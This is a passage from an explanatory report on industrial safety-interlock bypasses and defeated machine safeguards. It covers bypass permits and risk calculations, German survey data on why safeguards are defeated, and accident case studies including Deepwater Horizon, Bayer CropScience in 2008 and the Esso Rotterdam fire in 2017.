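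Torres-Echeverria's rule is to hold the bypassed sensor open, which counts as a vote to trip, whenever the group needs two or more votes, and closed when one vote is enough, because holding it open would then trip the plant. Holding one sensor of a 2oo2 pair closed removes the protection even if the other sensor is healthy, because the trip needs both votes and can get only one. A common-cause failure can also still disable the sensor left in service during a bypass, for example if two transmitters share a power supply and it fails.

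Some companies avoid the added risk of an override by shutting down for every test. Torres-Echeverria cites two other policies from the Norwegian PDS reliability method. One is to run with reduced protection but shut down if none would remain. The other is to continue production with no protection, in which case safety during the test depends on what the crew puts in place of the automatic trip.

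### The steps of a controlled override

Most plants manage overrides through a permit, a form that one person must complete and another must approve. Deshpande illustrates the Port Arthur version with a gasoline tank. About once in ten years, somebody routes fuel to the wrong tank and the tank starts to overfill, which could cause a fire and kill a worker. A high-level alarm calls an operator to stop the flow. If that fails, a SIL 2 trip closes the filling valve. In the example, the trip's own level sensor develops a fault, and the operator wants to bypass it so that filling can continue.

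To request a bypass, the operator first checks that the tank is not actually full, then records the instrument, the reason, the work order, the equipment affected, and whether the bypass would leave any equipment without relief protection. For a jumper wire, the installer also records the cabinet, terminal strip and terminal number so that others can find it. An error at this stage can lead someone to disable the wrong device, so AIChE wants clear labels on the equipment.

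IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a protective device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The standard's clauses appear in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper Elliott wrote for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software. To do this analysis properly, a shift crew needs to know what the trip prevents and which other protections remain. At many sites, that information exists only in hazard-analysis reports. The Port Arthur site put it in a database, along with substitute measures that experienced operators had suggested and their supervisors had checked.

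The refinery does not require this assessment for a start-up bypass. Deshpande explains that the trip has already acted by then and that the start-up procedure provides the extra monitoring. But demands on the trip are likely to be most frequent during start-up, so the exemption is reasonable only if whoever wrote the start-up procedure did an equivalent review beforehand. AIChE lists improper use of a start-up bypass as the lesson of an accident at the gas company Airgas.

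A shift or process supervisor signs to confirm that the substitute measures are in place, or authorises the operator to sign instead. Letting the operator sign is practical at night, but it means that a signed form does not prove that a supervisor looked at the job. AIChE warns that time pressure can push approvers into a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. Its list of accidents includes one at Sterigenics, where the approver had too little training and nobody had put substitute measures in place.

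**Substitute protection.** If the crew's measures fail to stop an accident with probability q, the formula becomes:

effective PFD = (1 − f) × PFD + f × q

If q is 0.1, the rate HSE assumes for an operator in a well-designed system, 88 hours of override give an effective PFD of about 0.006, and the function stays in SIL 2. Putting the measures in place is the most valuable step in the procedure, provided they are independent of the protection the plant already relies on.

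In the tank example, Port Arthur's suggested measures are only partly independent of the protections already included in the risk assessment. One measure is to watch the level continuously during filling. But the assessment already includes an operator's response to a high level, so asking the same person to watch the same reading more closely cannot reduce the risk by another factor of ten. Other measures on the list are better. Checking that the valves lead to the right tank, and that the batch will fit in the space left, makes an overfill less likely in the first place. Comparing the rise in level with the flow rate can reveal a faulty level reading.

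AIChE also asks crews to test any substitute instrument before the bypass begins, and to give the person on watch clear instructions about what to do immediately if an emergency alarm sounds. Without them, that person may start troubleshooting, as the Martinez crew did.

The Port Arthur refinery allows a bypass for 60 hours, or five shifts, with space on the form for renewals by the equipment owner, the control-room operator and a supervisor. After that, a shift supervisor or superintendent must authorise any extension for a stated number of hours. When those run out, the refinery must provide equivalent protection by other means through management of change, the formal review that companies carry out before they alter a plant or its procedures.

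The 60-hour limit is generous. It is 0.7% of a year, so unless the substitute measures work, one full-length bypass of a trip with a PFD of 0.005 carries more risk than the rest of the year. The procedure also equates the limit with the mean time to repair. If repairs averaged 60 hours, many would take longer and extensions would become routine. The form lets a shift supervisor grant both the original bypass and the extension, so anyone more senior may not hear about a late repair. CCPS recommends re-evaluating any permit that runs for many hours, because conditions around the equipment may have changed since the review.

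Many companies use a temporary management of change instead of a bypass permit, according to AIChE. It suits a longer override because it brings in people from outside the shift. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, SINTEF, 2008) lists what such a review should cover, including effects on other systems and on the independence of the protection layers. However, a temporary change can last for years if nobody enforces the end date.

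**Alarm, logbook and handover.** The control room should show when a function is in bypass, and IEC 61511 lists this among the information operators may need on their screens. Port Arthur posts the form at the control panel, enters every change in the shift books and requires the outgoing crew to tell the incoming crew in person. The refinery's earlier paper system failed because the panel operator, shift supervisor and outside operator could each hold a copy of the same form showing a different status, so the refinery replaced it with an electronic form. Deshpande reports better handovers since then, but gives no figures for how long bypasses lasted before or after the change.

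Hauge and Lundteigen want procedures to cover both how to remove an override and how to check that it is gone. Suppose a technician tests a trip once a year, forgets to take it out of bypass one time in a hundred, and nobody notices until the next test. The trip is then out of service for an average of 1% of the time, the same as with 88 hours of planned override every year. Testing twice as often does not change this average, since it doubles the chances to forget and halves the time each mistake lasts. If the next shift finds the mistake within 12 hours, its contribution to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls to about 0.00001.

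An override appears in a logbook only if somebody knew about it. The AIChE list attributes the bypass of a safety interlock at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain to inadequate maintenance training and to procedures that nobody had properly updated after a change of device. Such a bypass has no permit that could expire, and only a test of the safety function itself is likely to find it.

### Keys, timers and software

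A procedure works only if people follow it, so plants add physical and electronic barriers. IEC 61511 requires protection against unauthorised use of bypasses, for example by key locks or passwords. It also requires the plant to tell operators the maximum time allowed in bypass. A note in the standard suggests considering automatic enforcement of time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses, but neither is required. A cap is useful because a second bypass can remove the protection that the hazard review for the first one relied on.

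With a key switch, the operator has to get a key before bypassing a trip, so a supervisor has a chance to refuse. Elliott notes that a switch doesn't record who used it and that people can turn the wrong one. If the key is left in the lock or kept in a shared drawer, anyone can use it. Shared passwords have the same problem, and CCPS warns against them. AIChE cites poor access control over a bypass and a slow response to earlier audits and near misses as factors in the explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illinois.

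Plants must also lock the valves that isolate an instrument from its pipe. Closing one can defeat a trip as effectively as a software bypass, without showing up as a bypass on the screen.

A timer ends a bypass that operators have forgotten to remove. CCPS recommends automating both the start and the end of a start-up bypass, so that nobody has to set it by hand. How much protection a timer gives depends on the safety time. In the earlier example, a furnace tube that lost its flow took 17 minutes to reach its limit. A five-minute timer would restore the trip with 12 minutes to spare, even if the flow stopped at the moment the bypass began. A 30-minute timer would still limit the yearly hours of override, but the plant could not rely on it to prevent that accident.

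The start-up step may take longer than the safe period. When the timer runs out, the furnace trips and the crew must begin again, which gives them a reason to look for another bypass, as operators at the Esso refinery did before its 2017 fire. To set the timer, plants therefore need a realistic estimate of the work as well as of the hazard. The timer is of little use if an untimed switch does the same job.

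Software can combine a password, a timer and an automatic record, but it can also fail in new ways. Elliott notes that if operators apply bypasses through the ordinary control system and it breaks down, they may be unable to see either the process or the list of active bypasses. Important alarms can also get lost among the many screens. The engineering workstation used to program the safety system is a worse choice, because someone could change the protective logic by mistake. IEC 61511 prohibits its use as the operator's interface. Technicians may still force individual signals for maintenance. Kenexis says this practice was once considered unacceptable and is now acceptable only under strict procedures and access controls.

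Some controls on overrides can favour production. Schneider's software, for example, can stop an operator from removing a bypass while the process is in a potential trip condition, to prevent an accidental shutdown. This is sensible if the bypassed sensor is still faulty and reads low. But if the reading is true, the software keeps the trip disabled when the plant needs it. The operator then needs a separate shutdown button that the bypass does not affect, and has to recognise the danger in time to use it.

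### Keeping count

To know the effective PFD of a trip, a company has to add up its override hours and compare them with the hours the original risk assessment allowed. Control systems often record the necessary data. *Inhibits and Overrides* (2011), a Norwegian master's thesis, analysed operator logs from several installations run by the oil company Statoil. It looked for long-lasting overrides, redundant signals that operators had overridden at the same time, and periods of unusually high override activity. These correspond closely to the fraction of time, the loss of redundancy and the overlap with disturbed conditions that matter in the calculations.

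Hauge and Lundteigen list the number of overrides longer than eight hours among the measures a plant should track. This helps identify prolonged repairs and forgotten permits, but it can miss a large share of the exposure. Eleven overrides of just under eight hours each would not be counted, although together they would last almost 88 hours and lower the furnace trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

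## How often safeguards are overridden, and why

Companies seldom publish counts of their overrides. Some of the most detailed figures come from Germany, where the statutory accident insurers have run two surveys. Both cover factory machines such as lathes and presses rather than process plants. Safeguards on these machines keep people away from moving parts, and include fixed fences, doors with interlocks that stop the machine when opened, and light barriers that detect a hand. Machine-safety specialists call overriding a safeguard "defeating" it.

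### Two German surveys

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports on 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% defeated permanently and 23% temporarily. The company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of nearly a third.

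The same project examined 202 machines. Inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out. Every machine in the sample had a defeated safeguard, so the sample shows how people defeat them but not how common the practice is. The usual target was the switch that detects whether a door is closed. Many of these switches work with a separate metal tongue on the door. If somebody unscrews the tongue and leaves it in the switch, the machine runs as if the door were shut. Switch manufacturers admitted in private that they sold far more tongues than switches. Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average.

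Germany's accident insurers surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022 for DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard. On 17.2% of machines, people defeated the safeguard for particular tasks and then restored it. On the other 10%, it stayed defeated, which also endangers anyone who does not know about it.

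The drop from 37% to 27.2% is weak evidence of improvement, because the first figure is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in all sectors. In the later survey, the estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6%, compared with 23.6% in the energy, textile, electrical and media sectors and 22.4% in chemicals and raw materials. Even so, 57.3% of respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% believed the opposite.

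When asked which tasks most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named fault clearance, 52.1% set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. Process plant operators similarly tend to override trips during start-up and fault-finding.

In 50.7% of cases, the respondent said a superior knew about the defeated safeguard, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Manufacturers also set a poor example, as 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards, mostly during installation and commissioning. Some machines arrived with a substitute tongue for defeating the door switch.

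DGUV compared companies where superiors tolerated defeating, at least in some circumstances, with companies where they did not:

| | Defeating tolerated | Defeating not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Accident rate linked to defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as a sign of management's huge influence. That is plausible, but the table shows only a correlation. An accident investigation may reveal that a manager knew about a defeated safeguard, so the accident could be what leads a respondent to report tolerance. Some respondents oversee many companies, which gives them more chances to have seen both a tolerant manager and an accident. Company size may also matter. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at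 37.1%, against 23.1% in large firms. Small firms were also more tolerant and much less likely to consider the problem when buying a machine.

All these percentages are estimates by people who chose to answer a questionnaire, which DGUV distributed at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media. The figures may be too high if people who worry about defeated safeguards were more likely to respond, or too low because respondents can't count what operators hide from them. At least one of the results is wrong. DGUV states that everyone who found defeating safeguards acceptable or tolerable worked in a small firm, but 18.6% of respondents held that view and only 14% worked in small firms.

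A Swiss survey of 300 companies also suggests that the practice is widespread. It found defeated protective devices in half of them, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020).

None of this gives a rate for process plants. The 22.4% for the chemical sector refers to machines in those companies, not to the trips on their reactors. A machine door can get in an operator's way many times a shift, whereas a furnace trip is unnoticeable until it acts, so operators are probably tempted to bypass it less often. The reasons people give for overriding safeguards are more likely to apply to process plants than the percentages are.

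### Work that cannot be done with the safeguard on

People had defeated a safeguard for automatic running on 100 of the 202 machines that Apfeld and colleagues examined. Sixty of those 100 machines offered no safe way to make the manual interventions the work required. For set-up, programming and other special tasks, the figure was 63 out of 82.

One of their examples is a computer-controlled milling machine that finished large, one-off moulds to an accuracy of a hundredth of a millimetre. Before each job, the operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a reference point inside the mould, but could not see well enough through the closed door's window. The machine's set-up mode limited the cutter to 50 revolutions a minute, but the cutter needed at least 5,000 to avoid breaking when it touched the metal. The operators therefore kept a spare tongue in the door switch, which let the machine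 run at full speed with the door open.

The machine dated from 2001 and complied with the European safety standard for its type, but nobody could have done the job while following the rules. A trip based on diesel flow alone would have created the same conflict at Martinez.

An override of this kind also hides the fault that caused it. Once the operators work around the problem, production continues and neither the buyer nor the manufacturer hears about it, so the next machine may have the same defect.

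### A certain gain and an unlikely loss

Other overrides are merely convenient. When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about motives, 43% of the answers were about working faster, coping with time pressure or raising output. The person who overrides a safeguard gets this benefit immediately and almost every time, while an accident is unlikely on any one occasion.

Operators can learn little from experience about the danger of bypassing a trip. The furnace in the earlier calculations loses flow 0.1 times a year. If an operator bypasses its low-flow trip for one hour a week, a loss of flow will coincide with the bypass about once in 1,700 years, which is far longer than any career. A company with 100 such furnaces, all run the same way, should expect this about every 17 years.

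If a loss of flow during a bypass caused a fire as costly as the one at Martinez, each hour of bypass would still have an expected cost of about $4,000, although the operator would almost always see no cost.

On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the German machine operators rated the danger from the defeated safeguard at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe at the machine. Apfeld and colleagues' explanation is that people learn from experience, and after a thousand occasions on which nothing happened, they come to believe that nothing ever happens.

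The inspectors' ratings are opinions too, but 27 accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on the 202 machines. The defeated safeguard did not cause all of them. People who already thought the danger was low may also have been more willing to defeat the safeguard. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether that belief came before or after they defeated it.

### False alarms and Deepwater Horizon

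People also override safeguards because of false alarms and false trips, which interrupt sleep or production and make the next warning less believable. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon is a well-known case. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

The rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, later testified that the crew kept the general alarm "inhibited". Detectors still reported gas to a control panel but did not sound the alarm throughout the rig. "They did not want people woken up at 3 a.m. from false alarms," Williams said, according to Fox News' *Rig worker*. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reports that the alarm had been inhibited for a year.

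The crew had an understandable reason for doing this. According to its owner, Transocean, the rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms. If any one of 300 detectors could sound the general alarm, and each gave a false alarm only once in 20 years, the crew would still be called out needlessly 15 times a year.

In a statement quoted in Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), Transocean said that the arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice, and that the bridge monitored every alarm. The mariners' website gCaptain also defended it in *Critical Alarms* (2010), arguing that the inhibited alarms still sounded a buzzer on the bridge and that they could affect only the response to the blowout, since no alarm on the rig could have prevented it.

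The inhibit did not cause the blowout, and it did not silence every alarm, since the chief mechanic heard several gas alarms in the engine control room. But it meant that someone on the bridge had to sound the general alarm by hand. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the rig's procedures required the general alarm once two gas detectors had activated, and the crew did not sound it. The report also cites an audit from seven months earlier that found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order, which weakens Transocean's claim that all the detectors were in good condition.

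An earlier general alarm might not have saved the people who died. The US Coast Guard believes that the crew on the drill floor, where the well fluids were coming out, suffered fatal injuries in the initial explosions. It gives more weight to the engines. Gas detectors in the engines' air intakes raised an alarm but were never set to stop the engines automatically, and the crew had no training or procedure on when to stop them by hand. Prompt action might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. Removing every inhibit would not have stopped the engines, because the designers had left this step to people.

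Under the procedure, a person in effect did the voting that simple logic could have done. If the system had sounded the general alarm automatically only when two detectors agreed, the 15 needless alarms a year would have fallen to about 0.6, assuming that false alarms were independent and the crew repaired each faulty detector within a day. Requiring the two detectors to be in the same area would have reduced them further. The crew could then have kept the automatic alarm and still slept.

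### How an override becomes normal

The rig's crew had also bypassed a system that was supposed to cut the electrical power automatically if a ventilation failure might let gas into an enclosed area. This override had been in place much longer than the one on the alarm. According to the US Coast Guard, somebody had told the chief electrician that the bypass was already five years old and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". These statements show how people can come to justify an override by its age and how common it is, though neither is a reason to think it safe.

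The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers analysed the damage each time and judged it acceptable, and they took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed NASA's rules. A permit system for overrides can drift in the same way. A supervisor who renews a bypass for the fifth time may fill in the form correctly but rely mainly on nothing having gone wrong during the first four.

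In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account, in which work takes place between three boundaries: going out of business, an unacceptable workload, and losing control of the hazard. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, so it moves towards the third. People can easily tell when they are near the financial and workload boundaries, but they often discover the safety boundary only when they cross it. Several layers of protection make that boundary harder to see, because defeating one layer has no visible effect while the others still work.

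The German findings fit this account. In 69% of cases, people who had defeated a safeguard for a special task left it defeated during automatic running, although they could nearly always have restored it quickly. But drift is easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Many old deviations never hurt anybody, and neither theory gives a way to predict which ones will. In practice, the idea is useful for making companies suspicious of "it has always been like this" as a reason.

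### Discipline or better design

The German surveys give some support for responding to overrides by enforcing the rules. In the earlier survey, 40 of the 100 machines with safeguards defeated for automatic running already had a safe way to do the work. Of the operators, 58% did not know what consequences they might face, and companies tolerated overrides in almost 60% of cases. In the later survey, two-thirds of respondents wanted a clear commitment from management and nearly half wanted tougher action.

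The other response is to remove the reason for the override. Apfeld's article *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012) recommends that designers first minimise the incentive to defeat a safeguard, then make it difficult to defeat, and then make the machine detect tampering. A coded tongue that fits only one switch makes the safeguard harder to defeat. The control system can detect tampering by checking whether the door signal makes sense. If somebody must open the door to load each workpiece but the switch never registers an opening, the machine stops. The article also recommends training and penalties, but not as substitutes for a workable machine.

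The two sides disagree most about cases like the 40 machines. Supporters of discipline think people chose convenience over an available safe method, while supporters of design think the safe method was too poor to use. Apfeld and colleagues found some evidence to back the supporters of design. The safeguard blocked the view at five of the eight machining centres in this group, and it slowed the work at seven of the 12 computer-controlled lathes and milling machines. These numbers are too small to settle the disagreement, and it may still be reasonable to require a slower method.

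The order of the measures matters more than the choice between them. If people can't do the job with the safeguard on, punishment mainly teaches them to hide the override. Hiding it is easy, because people could quickly undo 90% of the overrides in the sample before an inspection. About 30% of the operators already sometimes hid faults and fixed them alone. But once a safe and practical method exists, a company has good reason to insist on it.

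### Safe set-up modes and the German assessment matrix

A safe set-up mode replaces one form of protection with another. The operator can open the door, but the machine then moves only slowly, and only while the operator holds down an enabling switch. DGUV tells manufacturers to provide modes in which people can set up, maintain and troubleshoot a machine without defeating its safeguards. The flame-loss trip that arms automatically during start-up applies the same principle to a furnace.

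To find out which modes a machine needs, the accident insurers' research institute developed an assessment matrix. It is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, and is available as a web application, DGUV's *MaSeM*. The user works through it task by task:

1. List the tasks that people perform on the machine, such as loading, cleaning and clearing faults.
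2. Match each task to an operating mode. Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster by a maker of safety equipment, lists automatic running, set-up, test run, process monitoring and service.
3. Ask whether the mode permits the task, and whether somebody can do it without defeating a safeguard.
4. Rate how much easier the task would be without the safeguard: no benefit, a minor one or a substantial one.
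5. Where there is an incentive, change the design or add a mode, then assess the machine again.

If the answer at the third step is "no", DGUV explains, the machine is unsafe whatever its ratings at the fourth. The milling machine with the 50-revolution limit would fail the third step, because its set-up mode permitted the task but made it impossible to do. The matrix would have exposed the problem before the purchase if someone who knew the work had listed the task. In over half of the cases in the 2006 study, the buyer had not taken operators' wishes into account.

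An extra operating mode with too little protection can itself become an officially permitted override. Some machines have a process-observation mode, which lets the operator watch the work with very limited safeguards. Apfeld and colleagues accept this mode in individual cases where there is no alternative, but report that people often misuse it.

There is little evidence that this approach reduces overrides. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, researchers adapted the matrix for machines already in use. Five safety practitioners at four plants in Quebec applied the adapted tool to 18 machines and 37 activities, and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. The researchers did not measure whether workers then defeated fewer safeguards or had fewer accidents.

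The best indirect evidence comes from comparing types of safeguard. In the 2020 to 2022 survey, 45.4% of respondents said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors. Only 14.9% said so of light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV attributes the lower figure to these devices being less of a hindrance. But light barriers are also harder to defeat with simple tools, so part of the difference may be due to the effort required rather than the incentive.

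Germany has also changed its practice since 2006. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists examples of good design, training modules, work on standards and an app for the matrix. These measures may explain why most safety professionals believe safeguards are now defeated less often, but the high estimate for wood and metal companies is evidence against a decline. A stronger test would be to count defeated safeguards on machines before and after the owner adds a safe mode, and compare the results with counts from similar machines left unchanged.

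## Accidents at process plants with overridden interlocks

Accident investigations can show how overriding a safeguard leads to harm, which surveys of the practice cannot. Five accidents at process plants show different ways this can happen. The most fully documented are an explosion at a pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008 and a furnace fire at a Dutch refinery in 2017. The important questions in each case are what the override was meant to gain, who knew about it, whether the interlock would have prevented the accident, and how the loss compared with the production saved.

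### Bayer CropScience, West Virginia, 2008

At 10:33 p.m. on 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience plant in the town of Institute. The explosion killed two operators whom control room staff had sent to find out why the pressure was rising. Doctors treated eight other people, six of them volunteer firefighters, for possible chemical exposure, and the authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

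The vessel, called the residue treater, disposed of waste from the production of methomyl, an insecticide. The plant made methomyl in a mixture of solvents, crystallised it, and separated the crystals in centrifuges. It then distilled the remaining liquid to recover the solvents, which left a residue that normally contained up to about 22% methomyl. In the residue treater, the methomyl broke down in hot solvent until less than 0.5% was left, so the plant could then burn the liquid in a boiler.

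Methomyl gives off heat and gas as it decomposes. The reaction needs no other chemical to start, and it speeds up as the temperature or concentration rises. At 135 °C, methomyl decomposed almost as fast as it entered this vessel, and a large volume of solvent absorbed the heat. A low temperature was dangerous because methomyl would accumulate, and a large quantity could then react at once when the liquid warmed up.

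Three interlocks therefore kept the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was below a limit and liquid was circulating. Before opening the valve, operators were supposed to fill about 30% of the vessel with clean solvent, start the circulation pump and heat the solvent. The written procedure warned that heating the vessel with more than 1.3% methomyl in it could cause a runaway reaction.

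The operators had trouble getting the heater to reach the minimum temperature. The original design called for only 85 °C, but the methomyl did not break down well enough at that temperature, so engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added the heater. More than one operator told the CSB that it could reach only about 130 °C. It may have been too small from the start or may have deteriorated. In their causal diagrams, the investigators describe its performance as "degraded" and fault the maintenance programme for missing the problem.

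With such a heater, a working interlock would have blocked every start-up. Some operators bypassed the interlock once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature and opened the feed valve by hand. The first methomyl to decompose then supplied the missing heat. The override let production begin without anyone having to repair the heater or review the temperature limit.

In earlier start-ups, the vessel had been nearly hot enough and already contained solvent, so bypassing the interlock was a small departure from the procedure. But the bypass removed the temperature limit altogether, so the valve could open at 60 °C as well as at 130 °C. If the chemistry allowed it, lowering the trip point to 125 °C after a review would have solved the operators' problem and still kept methomyl out of a cold vessel.

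### Who knew at Bayer, and why the crew restarted

Operators did not have the password needed to bypass the temperature interlock. According to the CSB, however, supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that caused trouble during start-up. In the press statement *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the investigations manager said that earlier bypasses were done "with managers' knowledge", but the full report describes management as too far removed from the process to know about them.

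These accounts may refer to different levels of management. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer replaced the first-line supervisor of each crew with self-directed teams and made one production leader responsible for four teams. The people who left their passwords active could have known about the bypasses while more senior managers did not.

The company had other opportunities to learn about the problem. In 2005, a team analysing the unit's hazards recorded that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system. But the team assumed that the interlocks would always be active, and concluded that the residue treater needed no further protection. It had examined 37 parts of the process in 12 days of about six hours each, or less than two hours per part. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had asked the plant to revise its rules for temporarily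 bypassing interlocks, for example during start-up.

By August 2008 the methomyl unit had been shut down for a long time while Bayer installed a new control system and replaced the residue treater. Management had set no deadline for the restart, but the plant needed methomyl to make another pesticide, Larvin. Demand for Larvin had risen, and stocks were running low. The CSB concluded that pressure to resume production led to a premature start-up.

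The self-directed team itself decided to start. Many of its members had been working 60 to 70 hours a week, and some had worked 18-hour shifts, although the investigators could not establish whether fatigue affected any decision. The operators had received formal training on the new control system for the Larvin unit but very little for methomyl. Their written procedure was an unapproved draft that did not explain how to operate the new system. Some units of measurement had changed, so the operators taped conversion charts to the console.

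### The 18 hours before the explosion

A missing valve upstream had let in too much of one solvent, and a broken cooling valve had made the imbalance worse, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. When the operators opened a centrifuge and found it empty, they concluded that the reactor had made no methomyl. Four laboratory samples taken over two days contained methomyl at concentrations of up to 4%, eight times the limit, but the crew was busy with other faults and did not act on the results. The residue going to the treater eventually contained as much as 40% methomyl.

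At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, the control-room operator opened the feed valve by hand. The vessel was nearly empty and unheated, because the crew had skipped the solvent fill. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them usually did. The programmers of the new control system had also left the circulation interlock bypassed, and nobody had restored it. Residue flowed in at about 1.5 gallons a minute.

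The night shift did not mention this at the 6 a.m. handover, so the outside operator on the day shift assumed the vessel was not in use and did not take the scheduled sample.

At 6:14 that evening, the crew started the circulation pump. The vessel was 30% full and at 60 to 65 °C. The control-room operator switched the heating to automatic and soon saw the temperature rise, much as it would in a normal start-up. The heat was coming from the decomposing chemicals. Somebody had left the heater's steam valve closed, but a faulty reading showed steam flowing.

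At 10:21 p.m. a programming error stopped the circulation, but the CSB concluded that by then even full cooling could not have stopped the reaction. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. The vent pipe had often clogged in earlier runs, so the control-room operator suspected another blockage and asked two colleagues to check it. They were approaching the vessel when it burst. The vessel had contained at least 40% methomyl, but its relief system had been sized for less than 2%.

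### What the interlock would have done, and what the explosion cost

The temperature interlock would almost certainly have prevented this sequence. It would have kept the feed valve closed at 4 a.m., more than 18 hours before the explosion. The crew would then have had to fill and heat the vessel, and would probably have found the closed steam valve when the solvent did not warm up.

It is less certain that a properly prepared vessel could have safely handled the 40% residue. The interlock measured temperature, not concentration. The procedure did not require a sample of the incoming liquid, and the pipework had no sampling point. An active interlock would have forced the crew to start correctly but would not have corrected the faults upstream.

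This may explain why the CSB calls the override "a principal cause" in its press statement but leaves it out of the five causes formally listed in its report. Those five are the poor review before start-up, the inadequate training, the faulty equipment, the unprepared vessel and the runaway reaction in the over-concentrated residue. Removing the override would have prevented the accident, but so would several other corrections.

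Bayer never rebuilt the unit. The investigators give no total cost, but the override could have avoided little more than a heater repair and some delay to the restart. The accident could have been much worse. A tank that could hold 37,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet from the residue treater. The exploding vessel flew in another direction, and a steel shield protected the tank from smaller debris. The CSB calculated that a direct hit near the top of the shield might have caused a release.

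The unit's monitor for methyl isocyanate was also out of service. It had malfunctioned in May and given false alarms, and the plant had not finished repairing it. The company's emergency staff did not know this and took the lack of an alarm as evidence that no gas had escaped.

### The Esso refinery, Rotterdam, 2017

The fire at the Esso refinery in Rotterdam on 21 August 2017 also followed a hurried restart, but operators there overrode a protective system that had already acted correctly. The Dutch Safety Board published its report, *Fire at Esso*, in July 2019. *Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) summarises that report for a database of industrial accidents. *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics* (Human Factors Engineering, 2019) combines the Board's report with ExxonMobil's public report.

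The fire was in a unit named the Powerformer, which turns naphtha, a light fraction of crude oil, into a mixture of other hydrocarbons. Six furnaces heated the unit. A pump sent liquid through the tubes of one of them, F1001, and an interlock cut off that furnace's fuel if the flow fell too low.

At about 7:30 p.m., a compressor's power cable short-circuited. The voltage dip stopped the fan of a boiler that recovered heat from the furnaces' exhaust gas, and the gas was automatically diverted to the chimney. An operator could find no reason for the diversion and managed to reset the system at 7:46. The pressure in the exhaust system then rose and tripped all six furnaces.

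The control-room operator and the shift leader decided to restart the furnaces while they were still hot, to avoid shutting down the whole Powerformer. Three furnaces were burning again by 7:50, F1001 and another by 8:09, and the last by 8:18. During the restart the control room received about 250 alarms every ten minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. In some ten-minute periods, more than 60 of these had the highest priority.

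According to Human Factors Engineering, the system warned at 8:15 that the pump feeding F1001 was overloaded, and the pump tripped at 8:25. Marsh puts the trip at 8:05, but 8:25 fits the sequence better because F1001 had restarted at 8:09. A spare pump should have taken over automatically, but it was out for maintenance and the control-room operator did not know this. The flow stopped and the interlock shut the furnace down.

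The operators assumed that the flow meters were faulty. At 8:29 someone bypassed the low-flow interlock with a switch on a panel near the furnace, and the control-room operator acknowledged the override. The burners were lit again a minute later, with no liquid moving through the tubes. At 9:22 control-room staff detected a fire. A tube had overheated and split, and more than 109 tonnes of liquid, mostly toluene and xylenes, spilled into the furnace, but nobody was hurt.

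### A timer that operators could avoid

ExxonMobil had recognised the danger of bypassing this interlock several years earlier. According to AIChE, the company had programmed a timer into the safety system that ended the bypass after five minutes of low flow. Operators thought five minutes was too short to finish their work, so they routinely used the older switches, which had no timer and which the company had left in place beside the furnace.

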